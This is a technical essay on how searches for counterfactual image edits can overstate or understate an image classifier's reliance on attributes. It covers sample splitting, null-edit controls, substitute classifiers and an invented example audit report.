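Qiu and colleagues summarise the 17 attacks on each person in three ways. "Best" counts a success if at least one attribute works, "average" is the mean success rate over the attributes, and "worst" counts a success only if all 17 work. The names are from the attacker's point of view. "Best" gives a lower bound on what this reference calls the worst-case flip rate, where a flip means that the model accepts the wrong person. The table gives the results for the same ResNet-101 model.

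| Wrong acceptances at the threshold | Best | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 99.29% | 93.98% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 100% | 97.35% | 79.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 76.64% | 19.84% |

The 76.64% in the last row is the mean success rate of 17 attacks, not an average effect, because each of the 17 edits came from its own search over the feature map. In the "worst" column, all 17 attributes worked for 94% of people at the loosest threshold, so for those people the success rate cannot distinguish one attribute from another.

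Differences between attributes do appear at the strictest threshold. Attacks guided by a slightly open mouth or arched eyebrows succeeded less than half the time, while those guided by pale skin or eyeglasses succeeded much more often. Qiu and colleagues infer that the models are more robust to changes in local shape than to changes in colour.

The editor could produce the same pattern, because an edit to the eyebrows alters a small part of the feature map, while a pale-skin edit alters most of the face. In the calculation above, an edit that changes ten times as many entries gives the search ten times as much scope. Eyeglasses fit this explanation better than the one based on colour, since they are a local shape but cover a sizeable area. They also cover the eyes, which may be especially important for recognising people.

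Another experiment in the supplement found a similar order with a different kind of model, a program that locates facial landmarks. The attack tried to make it place the eyes as if they were rotated by 90 degrees. The error relative to the attacker's target fell from 28.04 without an attack to 8.58 with eyeglasses and 10.72 with pale skin, but only to 23.42 with arched eyebrows. If the order depends mainly on how much room each edit gives the search, it should recur with another model. The experiment doesn't settle the question, because both networks could also be sensitive to colour changes. But it makes these success rates alone weak evidence for the conclusion about how the verification models were trained.

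Measures of edit quality can miss this problem. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* compared its own method, DiDAE, with a gradient search called SCE on a blond-hair classifier. SCE scored 96.5% on the measure of successful flips, and DiDAE scored 58.9%. But retraining the classifier on the edited pictures removed 35.5% of its remaining error with DiDAE and 23.4% with SCE, in a single run of SCE. Many of SCE's edits painted masks and textures on the faces. The quality measures counted these as good edits because they were calculated by the same kinds of networks that respond to such patterns.

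### Edits stronger than ordinary variation

Suppose a classifier's score falls by 0.02 for every unit of makeup, and the amount of makeup in ordinary portraits is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. Changing a face from the average amount to one drawn at random from that distribution changes the score by about 0.016 on average. A search that may add up to five units can change it by 0.10, about six times as much. The classifier is equally sensitive to makeup in both cases, and the search finds a larger change only because it allows larger edits.

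In ZOOM, Luo and colleagues limit each attribute's strength to between −30 and 30. These limits only have to keep the pictures from being ruined, which is a weaker requirement than keeping each attribute within the range of ordinary faces. The search doesn't always reach a limit, since the classifier's response may peak earlier. But when the response keeps growing, the score depends directly on where the researchers set the limit.

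A search can also force combinations of attributes that are rare in photographs. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) tested two diffusion methods on adding beards to women in CelebA. L-DVCE, which follows the gradient of a separate classifier, produced what an external classifier counted as a beard 74.83% of the time, often with visible artefacts. The paper's own method, C-VCE, stays closer to the combinations in its training data and succeeded only 1.27% of the time.

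Either method could mislead an auditor. An auditor relying on L-DVCE's pictures would give great weight to bearded women, although CelebA contains very few. With C-VCE, the auditor might conclude that beards on women don't affect the classifier, even though the editor had hardly ever added one.

A stronger search produces more artefacts. When Oueslati and colleagues increased L-DVCE's guidance to add smiles, the faces developed white patches and glowing teeth. L-DVCE scored 11.65 at its chosen setting on a realism measure where lower is better, but above 24 when they pushed the flip rate to 100%. A classifier may really respond to glowing teeth, but an auditor shouldn't attribute that response to smiling.

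Testing the result on new pictures doesn't remove this kind of error if the new edits are equally extreme. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a similar problem in choosing treatments from data. In its constructed example, a model is accurate overall, but the treatment that looks best is in a region with few observations and has no real benefit. Using one part of the sample to choose the treatment and another to evaluate it doesn't prevent the mistake. Image editors and classifiers likewise have few training examples of extreme edits, and a search for a large change will often select such edits.

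DiDAE changes each component of a picture's numerical description only as far as the lowest or highest value in a validation set. In the study's comparison, small fixed steps barely changed the faces and large ones made them unrealistic, while the data-based limits avoided both problems. But the limits apply to each component separately, so a permitted value can still form an unusual combination with the rest of the face. The highest value in a validation set is also an extreme, so a score measured there reflects an unusually strong edit.

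### Side effects that change the prediction

An editor may change hair colour when it should change only the hairstyle. If hairstyle has no effect on the classifier but hair colour does, an audit will give hairstyle a score it doesn't deserve. Let $w$ be the strength of the hairstyle edit, $\ell$ the amount of hair-colour change per unit of that strength, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the classifier's sensitivities to hairstyle and hair colour. For small edits, the measured change is approximately

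$$w(s_1+\ell s_2).$$

An edit's side effects also distort ordinary audits, but a search makes the error larger by selecting the pictures and strengths at which the side effect is greatest. Suppose one in ten versions of a hairstyle edit also turns the hair blond, which changes the score by 0.6, and the other nine leave the score unchanged. The average change is 0.06, but a search that finds the blond version gives a change of 0.6, which is then wrongly attributed to hairstyle.

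Side effects are common enough for this to happen often. Nair and colleagues found them in roughly a quarter of edits. At that rate, ten independent edits of one face have a 94% chance of including at least one with a side effect. An automatic check may miss it. In one example from Nair and colleagues, the editor changed the hair colour along with the hairstyle, and a multimodal language model still gave the edit 0.8 out of 1 on a standard score.

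Some side effects consistently go in one direction. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three image editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as depicting the person as a doctor or as a wheelchair user. None of the instructions mentioned skin colour, but the skin became lighter in 62–71% of the 5,040 results. The figure was 72–75% for portraits of Indian and Black people and 44% for portraits of White people.

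Two vision-language models made these judgements. Human raters who scored a subset of 500 pictures saw less lightening on average, but also found significant differences between racial groups. If an auditor used these editors to search for the effect of a doctor's coat, a classifier that responds to skin tone could appear to respond to the coat.

Image-editing models tend to change features together when those features occur together in their training photographs, as *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) notes. A classifier trained on similar photographs may have learned the same correlations, so an edit's unintended changes are likely to include some that the classifier is sensitive to.

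The side effect of an edit that most changes a classifier's output is often a change in the correct label. *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* (2019) used AttGAN to look for attribute changes that would make an age classifier rate a face as older. The study excluded AttGAN's young/old setting because an unrestricted search would probably have used it to make the face look older. Another setting, such as the one for baldness, could still age the face. The classifier would then be right to change its answer, but the score would count the change as dependence on baldness.

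A search that isn't restricted to one attribute often changes several at once. In tests on an age classifier, *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) found that six methods changed an average of 3.7 to 6.9 attributes per successful edit. If an auditor gave full credit to every attribute that changed, one flipped prediction would count as evidence that the classifier depends on each of them.

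Some of these extra changes can come from what the classifier has learned rather than from faults in the editor. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) points out that if a smile classifier has learned to associate smiling with gender, a search that reveals this association should change both attributes. A method that changes fewer attributes could look cleaner while hiding the classifier's dependence on gender. The number of changed attributes doesn't show whether the editor or the classifier is responsible, so the auditor needs to find out which changes affect the classifier.

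### Bars that must add up to one

Luo and colleagues rescale SIA's scores, like ZOOM's, so that the bars add up to 1. The tallest of $n$ bars must therefore be at least $1/n$, even if the classifier hardly responds to any of the attributes. Averaging over thousands of faces won't necessarily make the bars equal, because the editor may disturb the picture more when it adds lipstick than when it adds bangs. So the chart can rank attributes by how much the editor disturbs the picture, even if the classifier ignores all of them.

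A bar's height also depends on the other attributes in the chart. If bangs score 0.3 and the other attributes add up to 0.3, the bangs bar is at 50%. Adding two more hairstyles that score 0.3 each lowers it to 25%, even though the classifier is the same.

Comparisons before and after training are especially unreliable. Suppose bangs and lipstick both score 0.4 at first, so each attribute's bar shows 50% of the total score. After training, bangs score 0.1 and lipstick 0.02. The classifier's sensitivity to bangs has fallen by three quarters, but their bar has risen to 83%. A reader who sees only the charts would conclude that training made the classifier more dependent on bangs.

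Normalisation can also make a real dependence look smaller. Suppose only bangs affect a classifier, with a score of 0.10, and four other attributes score zero. The bangs bar is then 100%. If the search adds 0.09 of noise to every score, bangs score 0.19 and the others 0.09 each, so the bangs bar falls to 35% even though the bangs score has risen.

Noise also affects the standard deviation of SIA's scores, which Luo and colleagues treat as a measure of bias. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) examined similar measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups of people and found that sampling noise inflated all of them. By the same reasoning, a classifier that responds equally to every attribute would have a standard deviation above zero in any finite sample.

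### Scores based on the optimiser's movement

SIA scores each attribute by how far the search moved its setting, in steps of a fixed size $\eta$. If $g_t$ is the gradient for one attribute at step $t$, and the setting never reaches a limit, its total movement after $T$ steps is

$$\Big|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(g_t)\Big|=\eta T\,|2p-1|,$$

where $p$ is the share of steps with a positive gradient. The score therefore measures how consistently the gradient pointed in one direction, not how large it was.

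A search might adjust two attributes, earrings and lipstick, over 200 steps of fixed size $\eta$. The gradient for earrings is tiny but positive at every step, so the earrings setting moves by $200\eta$. The gradient for lipstick is large, but the loss peaks after 20 steps. The lipstick setting then moves back and forth across the peak and ends about $20\eta$ from where it started. Earrings score ten times as high as lipstick, although lipstick may have caused almost all of the change in the classifier's output.

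Even a gradient with a random sign produces some movement. If each of the 200 signs is an independent coin toss, the average distance is about

$$\eta\sqrt{\frac{2T}{\pi}}\approx11.3\,\eta,$$

or 6% of the maximum. Signs that change less often would usually produce more.

The score also depends on which attributes the photographs already have. Luo and colleagues report that only 6.5% of the people in CelebA's training set wear eyeglasses. Suppose the settings start at exactly 0 or 1, and adding eyeglasses would raise the loss for every face. The search could then raise the eyeglasses setting on the 93.5% of photographs that start at 0. If removing eyeglasses would raise the loss instead, the search could lower the setting on only the 6.5% that start at 1. The score would be about 14 times as high in the first case, even if the classifier responded equally strongly in both.

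### When the ranking survives

Scores obtained by search can overstate every effect and still rank the attributes correctly. If the classifier responds linearly to each attribute, and the search can move every attribute equally far relative to its ordinary variation, each attribute's score is its true sensitivity multiplied by the same constant. Adding the same amount of noise to each attribute wouldn't change the order of the expected scores either.

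An engineer who is only choosing which attribute to investigate first doesn't need accurate scores. Berman and colleagues likewise note that an experiment can identify the best treatment and still overestimate its benefit. In their simulations, the uncorrected estimate did best when the differences between treatments were large. The age classifier that Luo and colleagues trained to depend on bangs resembles this case, because the planted dependence was so strong that moderate inflation of the scores was unlikely to hide it.

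Ranking attributes by search score is less reliable when they differ in how often they have an effect. Suppose lipstick changes the classifier's score by 0.10 in every edit, while earrings change it by 0.5 in one edit out of 50 and otherwise have no effect. Lipstick has the larger average effect, 0.10 against 0.01, but a thorough search will rank earrings first because their largest effect is 0.5. That ranking is right for an attacker who can choose the earrings, but an auditor who wants to know what drives ordinary predictions needs the average effect.

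Different editing errors can also change how attributes rank. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* tested a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats and had learned to rely on water jets. The team first used a linear approximation to estimate how often moving along each direction in the picture's numerical description would flip the prediction. The water-jet direction ranked first with 444 estimated flips, followed by a direction automatically labelled "hertfordshire" with 309. The team then generated the pictures, ran the real classifier on them and checked that the intended component had moved. After these checks, 92 flips remained for the water-jet direction and only four for "hertfordshire". The checks supported the water-jet result, but an engineer who trusted the estimate for "hertfordshire" would have investigated a direction that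 hardly ever flipped the real classifier's prediction.

### When a search understates dependence

A search may stop too soon, so the true effect can be larger than the score it finds. The gradient search on rotated pictures missed most of the errors that an exhaustive search found. ZOOM's fixed-size steps caused a similar problem, flipping fewer predictions than ordinary gradient steps. Luo and colleagues suspect that the fixed-size steps restricted the search to a grid of strengths and made it skip better settings in between.

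The ranking of attributes can be wrong if the search gets stuck on some of them but not others. A gradient search can easily exploit an attribute with a smooth, steady effect. But an attribute that matters only above a certain strength may have a gradient of almost zero at the start, so the search can leave it unchanged, making it look as if the classifier doesn't respond to it.

ZOOM's objective can also lower the score. It penalises changes to the picture's overall structure, which restricts attributes such as long hair more than attributes such as eye colour. Its target is the reverse of the original prediction, so a face with an original prediction of 0.55 only has to reach 0.45. If a full-strength edit would lower the prediction to 0.05, an ordinary audit using that edit would record a change of 0.50, while a ZOOM search that reached its target exactly would record 0.10.

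## How can an auditor check that a searched result reflects reliance?

A search can find an attribute worth testing even when the attribute's score is inflated. To find out how much the classifier relies on that attribute, the auditor needs to measure its effect again, on photographs the search didn't use and with edits chosen without looking at the classifier's output.

Alavi built a program that separates the two steps. A vision-language model captions pictures that a classifier gets wrong, or nearly wrong, and pictures it labels correctly and confidently. A language model then turns the differences into guesses, such as "the background matters". The program adds or removes the suspected feature and compares the change in the classifier's score with the change under placebo edits. As in ZOOM's test with bangs, the right answer was known. The classifier had learned to recognise birds partly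 by their backgrounds and partly by a watermark, and the program identified both. The task was easier than a real audit because the program could choose from ready-made edits for exactly these shortcuts.

The program tested its guesses on pictures it had picked for their extreme scores. Almost any large edit moves an extreme score, so Alavi needed placebos. Without them, the test also flagged 9 of 28 edits that retraining had already taught the classifier to ignore. Testing on a fresh random sample of photographs avoids this problem.

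### Splitting the photographs

An auditor with a fixed collection can get a fresh sample by *sample splitting*:

1. Divide the photographs at random into two halves, keeping all photographs of the same person together.
2. Search the first half for the edit direction $d$ and strength $\lambda$ with the largest average effect.
3. Fix both.
4. Apply that single edit to every photograph in the second half and average the changes.

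If $\Delta_i(d,\lambda)$ is the change in the score of photograph $i$, and the halves $H_1$ and $H_2$ contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ photographs, then

$$(\hat d,\hat\lambda)=\arg\max_{d,\lambda}\Big|\frac1{n_1}\sum_{i\in H_1}\Delta_i(d,\lambda)\Big|,\qquad \text{estimate}=\frac1{n_2}\sum_{i\in H_2}\Delta_i(\hat d,\hat\lambda).$$

The second half of the photographs did not influence which edit was chosen, so its estimate of the effect is right on average, even if the search picked the edit by luck. Suppose 20 attributes have no average effect, but the changes each one causes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.10. With 100 photographs in the first half, the attribute with the largest increase will seem to raise the score by about 0.019, but its expected effect in the second half is zero.

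*Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2015) calls this "honest" estimation and contrasts it with "adaptive" estimation, which uses the same data for both steps. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) recommends splitting the sample for a problem much like the auditor's, in which researchers must first discover what to measure in a collection of documents. In simulations, *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) found that using all the data for both steps left a bias that shrank very slowly as the sample grew, while splitting the sample made the bias very small.

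Using only half the photographs for the estimate makes its margin of error about 41% wider than using all of them. *Using Recursive Partitioning to Find and Estimate Heterogenous Treatment Effects* (2018) adds that this margin does not include uncertainty from the selection step, and that the result can depend on the particular split. A different split might have led the auditor to test lipstick instead of bangs.

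Repeating the split many times reduces this dependence on chance, as *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (2025) recommends for online experiments. But each split can select a different attribute. *Identifying sparse treatment effects in high-dimensional outcome spaces* (2024) notes that combining the splits still tests whether there is any effect overall, but no longer identifies where it is. An auditor could report that 70 of 100 splits selected bangs and 30 selected lipstick, then test both on photographs set aside from the start. Testing several attributes requires a stricter significance threshold for each, and *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (2026) builds such a correction into the second step. With three attributes, the simplest correction lowers the usual 5% threshold to 1.7%.

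Sample splitting doesn't help if the auditor searches again on each photograph in the second half, because each new search can exaggerate the effect. Sample splitting also doesn't remove the editor's side effects. If the editor always lightens the skin when it adds bangs, it will do so in both halves.

### One direction for every face

Most searches for counterfactual images start over with each photograph. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) looked for a single direction that would work on all of them. Their editor, a diffusion autoencoder, stores most of a picture's recognisable content in a code of typically 512 numbers. They made thousands of random changes to one face's code and recorded the classifier's score and how different each resulting picture looked from the original. They then trained a small neural network to predict both from the code, and its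 gradient gave the direction.

Moving other faces in that direction flipped 96.0% to 97.5% of predictions, depending on the classifier (age or smile) and the collection of celebrity photographs. The direction came from one face, so only the distance could be adjusted for each of the others, whereas a separate search for each face could adjust all 512 numbers. A quirk in how the classifier handles a single photograph is therefore unlikely to explain flips on almost all the others.

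For each face, Sobieski and Biecek tried 128 distances along the direction and kept the one that best combined a changed prediction with a small visible change. The 96% is therefore the success rate of an attack that searches along one direction. To measure an average effect, they would have to choose a single distance using one set of faces and apply it to another set. Many predictions would probably still flip, because on the faces where the search succeeded, the classifier's confidence fell smoothly as the distance increased.

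*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* found that a fixed distance doesn't suit every face. The auditor can instead fix a rule, such as "raise the attribute to its 90th percentile in ordinary photographs". The distance then varies from face to face without depending on the classifier's output.

It is also unclear what the direction changes. For the age classifier, Sobieski and Biecek found it hard to name one attribute that changed in every picture. The direction altered the skin and mouth of one woman but mainly the upper lip of two men. Starting from five different faces gave five directions with similar flip rates but visibly different effects. For the smile classifier on one collection, three further directions at right angles to one another flipped 91%, 78% and 73% of predictions. The classifiers evidently respond to many combinations of changes,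 so a high flip rate for one combination doesn't single out an attribute.

In another test, they used an editor trained only on celebrity faces to attack a general ImageNet classifier. The edits changed the classifier's label from "cowboy hat" to "sombrero" on 90% of pictures and from "banjo" to "acoustic guitar" on 88%. They take this as evidence that the method works on unfamiliar images. But an editor trained only on faces is unlikely to be able to redraw a banjo as a guitar, so the classifier may have responded to some other change in the image. An auditor who finds a shared direction should therefore ask people which attributes it changes, then edit those attributes one at a time.

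### From searched words to real photographs

In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched over words and then tested the result on real photographs. They wrote a sentence template for ten kinds of animal, with slots for number, colour, appearance, gesture, background, weather and viewing angle. The weather slot had eight options, including "sunny", "foggy" and "humid". The image generator Midjourney turned each completed sentence into pictures, and a ResNet-101 classifier labelled them.

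A genetic algorithm chose the words. It started with 20 random sentences for each animal, favoured those whose pictures fooled the classifier, and combined their words into new sentences for up to eight generations. To keep the animal recognisable, it also rewarded pictures that CLIP scored as showing the right animal. Ten volunteers rated how clearly the pictures showed the intended animal, and the average was 8.1 out of 10 with the CLIP reward and 3.3 without it.

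| How the words were chosen | Pictures misclassified |
|---|---|
| No added words | 4.1% |
| At random | 36.5% |
| By the search | 84.7% |

The random row is closest to an audit, and it already shows that unusual scenes cause many errors. Each row uses new pictures, so the comparison is between groups of pictures, not between two versions of the same picture.

To find out which words were responsible, the team examined 198 misclassified pictures from the most successful sentences. "Green" appeared in 61.0% of the sentences, "stretching" in 53.3% and "foggy" in 46.3%. With eight weather words to choose from, "foggy" would appear in about 12.5% by chance. However, a harmless word can also become common in a genetic search, because new sentences inherit it along with a harmful one, so the frequencies only suggest which words to test. The team then wrote 12 new sentences with the frequent words,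 and the classifier got 72.9% of the resulting 48 pictures wrong.

The team then searched Google for photographs matching phrases such as "A cat is stretching" and "A horse in a foggy day". The classifier mislabelled 42% of 50 such photographs, compared with 14% of 50 found with randomly chosen words. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The team had chosen the words before looking at the photographs, and the photographs didn't come from Midjourney, so neither selection nor Midjourney's faults can easily explain the result.

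This is good evidence that the classifier makes more mistakes in the kinds of scene the search found. It is much weaker evidence about any single word, because the 42% combines several words. The two groups of photographs may also differ in other ways. Even without added words, the classifier's error rate on generated pictures ranged from 0% for sheep to 29.2% for dogs, so a fair comparison needs the same mix of animals in both groups. Fog can also hide a horse. If people struggle to recognise the animal too, the errors come from missing information and don't show that the classifier treats fog as a clue. A more direct test would add the same amount of fog to photographs of easily recognisable horses and check that people can still recognise them.

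### Does the edit also fool a substitute classifier?

A flip may depend on the exact weights of one network. To check this, Bender and colleagues trained a new network to imitate the original classifier, starting from different random weights, and ran it on the edited pictures. Their *non-adversarial rate* is the share of successful flips that also flip the substitute's prediction:

$$\text{NA}=\frac{\text{images on which both predictions flip}}{\text{images on which the original's prediction flips}}.$$

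One experiment tested four search methods on a smile classifier whose training photographs had a copyright tag correlated with smiling. The last column shows how much of the classifier's remaining error disappeared after retraining on the edited pictures with corrected labels.

| Method | Flips in the original | Non-adversarial rate | Flips in both, share of all images | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
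| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19.0% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 69.6% |

DiME flipped far more predictions than ACE, but most of its flips did not carry over to the substitute, and its pictures were much less useful for retraining. The non-adversarial rate ignores failed searches, so it needs to appear beside the flip rate. On an artificial dataset of squares, ACE had a non-adversarial rate of 100% but flipped only 3.4% of predictions.

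In *SCE-LITE-HQ*, Zeid and Bender (2026) use a smoothed substitute for the original classifier, trained to match its outputs, change gradually between training images, avoid extreme confidence and resist small adversarial changes. They report the non-adversarial rate and the *non-adversarial flip rate* (NAFR), the share of all edited images that flip the smoothed classifier. On a blond-hair classifier, their method had a non-adversarial rate of 86.7% and an NAFR of 72.0%, compared with 64.4% and 58.0% for DiME.

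Their method also uses a smoothed substitute to guide its search. When they used the original classifier's gradients instead, the non-adversarial rate fell from 86.7% to 44.4% and the NAFR from 72.0% to 28.0%. Part of this difference comes from the test itself, because the classifier that checks the edits was trained in much the same way as the substitute. A network with a different design and training would provide a more independent check. SCE, which Bender and colleagues developed, has a similar advantage in their comparison, although their test network started from different weights.

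If an edit flips both classifiers' predictions, the flip probably doesn't come from a fault in one set of weights. But the edit may still work through something other than the attribute it is named for, because separately trained networks can learn the same patterns invisible to people, as Ilyas and colleagues showed.

An edit may flip only the original because the search found a fault, the substitute is a poor imitation, or smoothing removed a real dependence. The auditor can check the imitation by comparing the two networks on edits that nobody optimised. Smoothing can remove a real dependence because training against small adversarial changes discourages a network from using faint patterns, even if the original relies on them for ordinary photographs. In that case, a low non-adversarial rate is correct for the substitute but misleading about the original.

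The rate also doesn't reliably predict how useful the edits are. On a blond-hair classifier that had learned to rely on gender, DiME's non-adversarial rate was 19.5%, while Zeid and Bender's method reached 100%. Retraining on the two sets of pictures removed almost the same share of the error, 21.7% and 21.6%.

### Controls that get the same search

For a fair comparison with the best of 100 real edits, the auditor should make 100 null edits of each face rather than one, for example with different random noise in the editor, and keep the largest change. In the earlier example of earrings with no systematic effect, 100 tries gave a typical score of about 0.08. If 100 null edits also give 0.08, the earrings have added nothing to the score.

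For unsearched edits, one null edit per picture is enough. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* compares removing an object with making a null edit. When the model answered without reasoning first, removing an object changed its answer probabilities by 0.061 more than a null edit did (95% interval 0.042 to 0.081), so the missing objects had an effect beyond that of the editor.

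An auditor can also compare the edit with a change in a random direction. If moving a face's code the same distance in a random direction flips as many predictions as moving it towards "bangs", the classifier may be reacting to any change of that size. *RolloutFaith* (2026), which examines edits inside models that predict future images, pairs each edit with a random one of equal size. It also tests the editors with no change requested, to detect any changes they make anyway.

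A completely random direction can be too harsh a control. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of language models, explains that such a direction almost certainly leads away from the network's normal patterns of activity, so it may disrupt the output for reasons unrelated to the feature under test. The study therefore adds, as controls, 20 directions for other features the network has learned. For faces, an auditor could use directions for 20 unrelated attributes, each with the same search budget and about the same amount of visible change. If bangs and these 20 attributes were equally influential, bangs would come first only about 5% of the time.

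An auditor can use a second editor to check whether the result depends on the first one's faults. Zhu and colleagues gave sentences optimised for Midjourney to six other image generators. The share of misclassified pictures was 93% with Midjourney and between 63% and 90% with the others. Much of the effect therefore came from the words, but some may have been specific to Midjourney. Agreement between two editors is less convincing if both were trained on similar photographs, because they may share side effects.

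An auditor should check whether the original label is still correct after each edit, since a search can find edits that an automatic checker wrongly accepts. Alavi tested a search program that painted over the main object, and CLIP, the automatic checker, still accepted 79–92% of those edits. When a perfect checker replaced CLIP, the program found almost no usable edits.

In a fresh sample, the auditor can use human checks to put limits on the flip rate. Let $r$ be the flip rate among the edits that passed the automatic check, and $b$ the share of those edits that are invalid. The flip rate among valid edits then lies between

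$$\frac{r-b}{1-b}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{r}{1-b}.$$

The lower limit assumes that every invalid edit caused a flip, and the upper limit assumes that none did. If people inspect 50 random edits and find no mistakes, the share of invalid edits, $b$, is probably below 5.8%. A measured flip rate of 10% then means that the flip rate among valid edits is between 4.5% and 10.6%.

Finally, the auditor can plot the share of flipped images against the number of random tries. The curve starts at the mean flip rate and, with enough tries over a finite list of edits, approaches the worst-case flip rate. A flat curve means a few images flip under almost any edit. A curve that keeps rising means many images flip under rare edits, so any single point on it depends as much on the search budget as on the classifier. Plotting the null edits on the same axes shows how much of the rise comes from the editor.

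### A report on an invented classifier

Suppose a company wants to know whether its smile classifier relies on glasses. It randomly selects 2,000 user-uploaded photographs of smiling people without glasses whom the classifier labels correctly. It then runs a 100-step search over 12 attributes on half of the photographs. Of the 12 attributes, glasses change the smile score most, by an average of 0.31.

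On the other 1,000 photographs, the editor adds each of 50 pairs of glasses in turn and also makes 50 null edits. People inspect every picture whose label changes and can still see the smile. With the glasses, the label never flips for 700 photographs, flips under one pair for 240, under five pairs for 50 and under 25 pairs for 10, for a total of 740 flips in 50,000 pictures. All pairs are weighted equally, and the ten-try result assumes ten different pairs chosen at random.

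| Measurement | Result | What the company can say |
|---|---|---|
| Searched score, first half | 0.31 | "Glasses ranked first among 12 attributes in our search, so we tested them." |
| Average effect compared with null edits | −0.020 (95% interval −0.023 to −0.017) | "Adding a pair from our list lowers the smile score of these users by 0.02 on average." |
| Mean flip rate | 1.5% (1.1% to 1.8%) | "A randomly chosen pair changes the label on about 15 photographs in 1,000." |
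| Flips within ten tries | 9.2% | "Someone who can test ten random pairs will find an error on about 9% of photographs." |
| Flips within all 50 tries | 30% (27% to 33%) | "On about 30% of photographs, at least one pair on our list causes an error." |
| Null edits | 0.2% of pictures; 4% of photographs within 50 tries | "The editor alone causes far fewer flips than the glasses do." |

The company can say that the classifier relies slightly on glasses and is vulnerable to them on nearly a third of the photographs, but not that glasses determine 30% of its smile predictions or typically change the score by 0.31.

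Now suppose that the 240 photographs that flip only once all flip under the same pair, which has mirrored lenses, and that this pair flips no others. If almost no users wear mirrored lenses, the average flip rate, weighted by what users wear, is about 1.0%. The worst-case rate stays at 30% as long as the mirrored pair is on the list, and falls to 6% if the company removes it. Readers therefore need the list of glasses and the flip rate for each pair.
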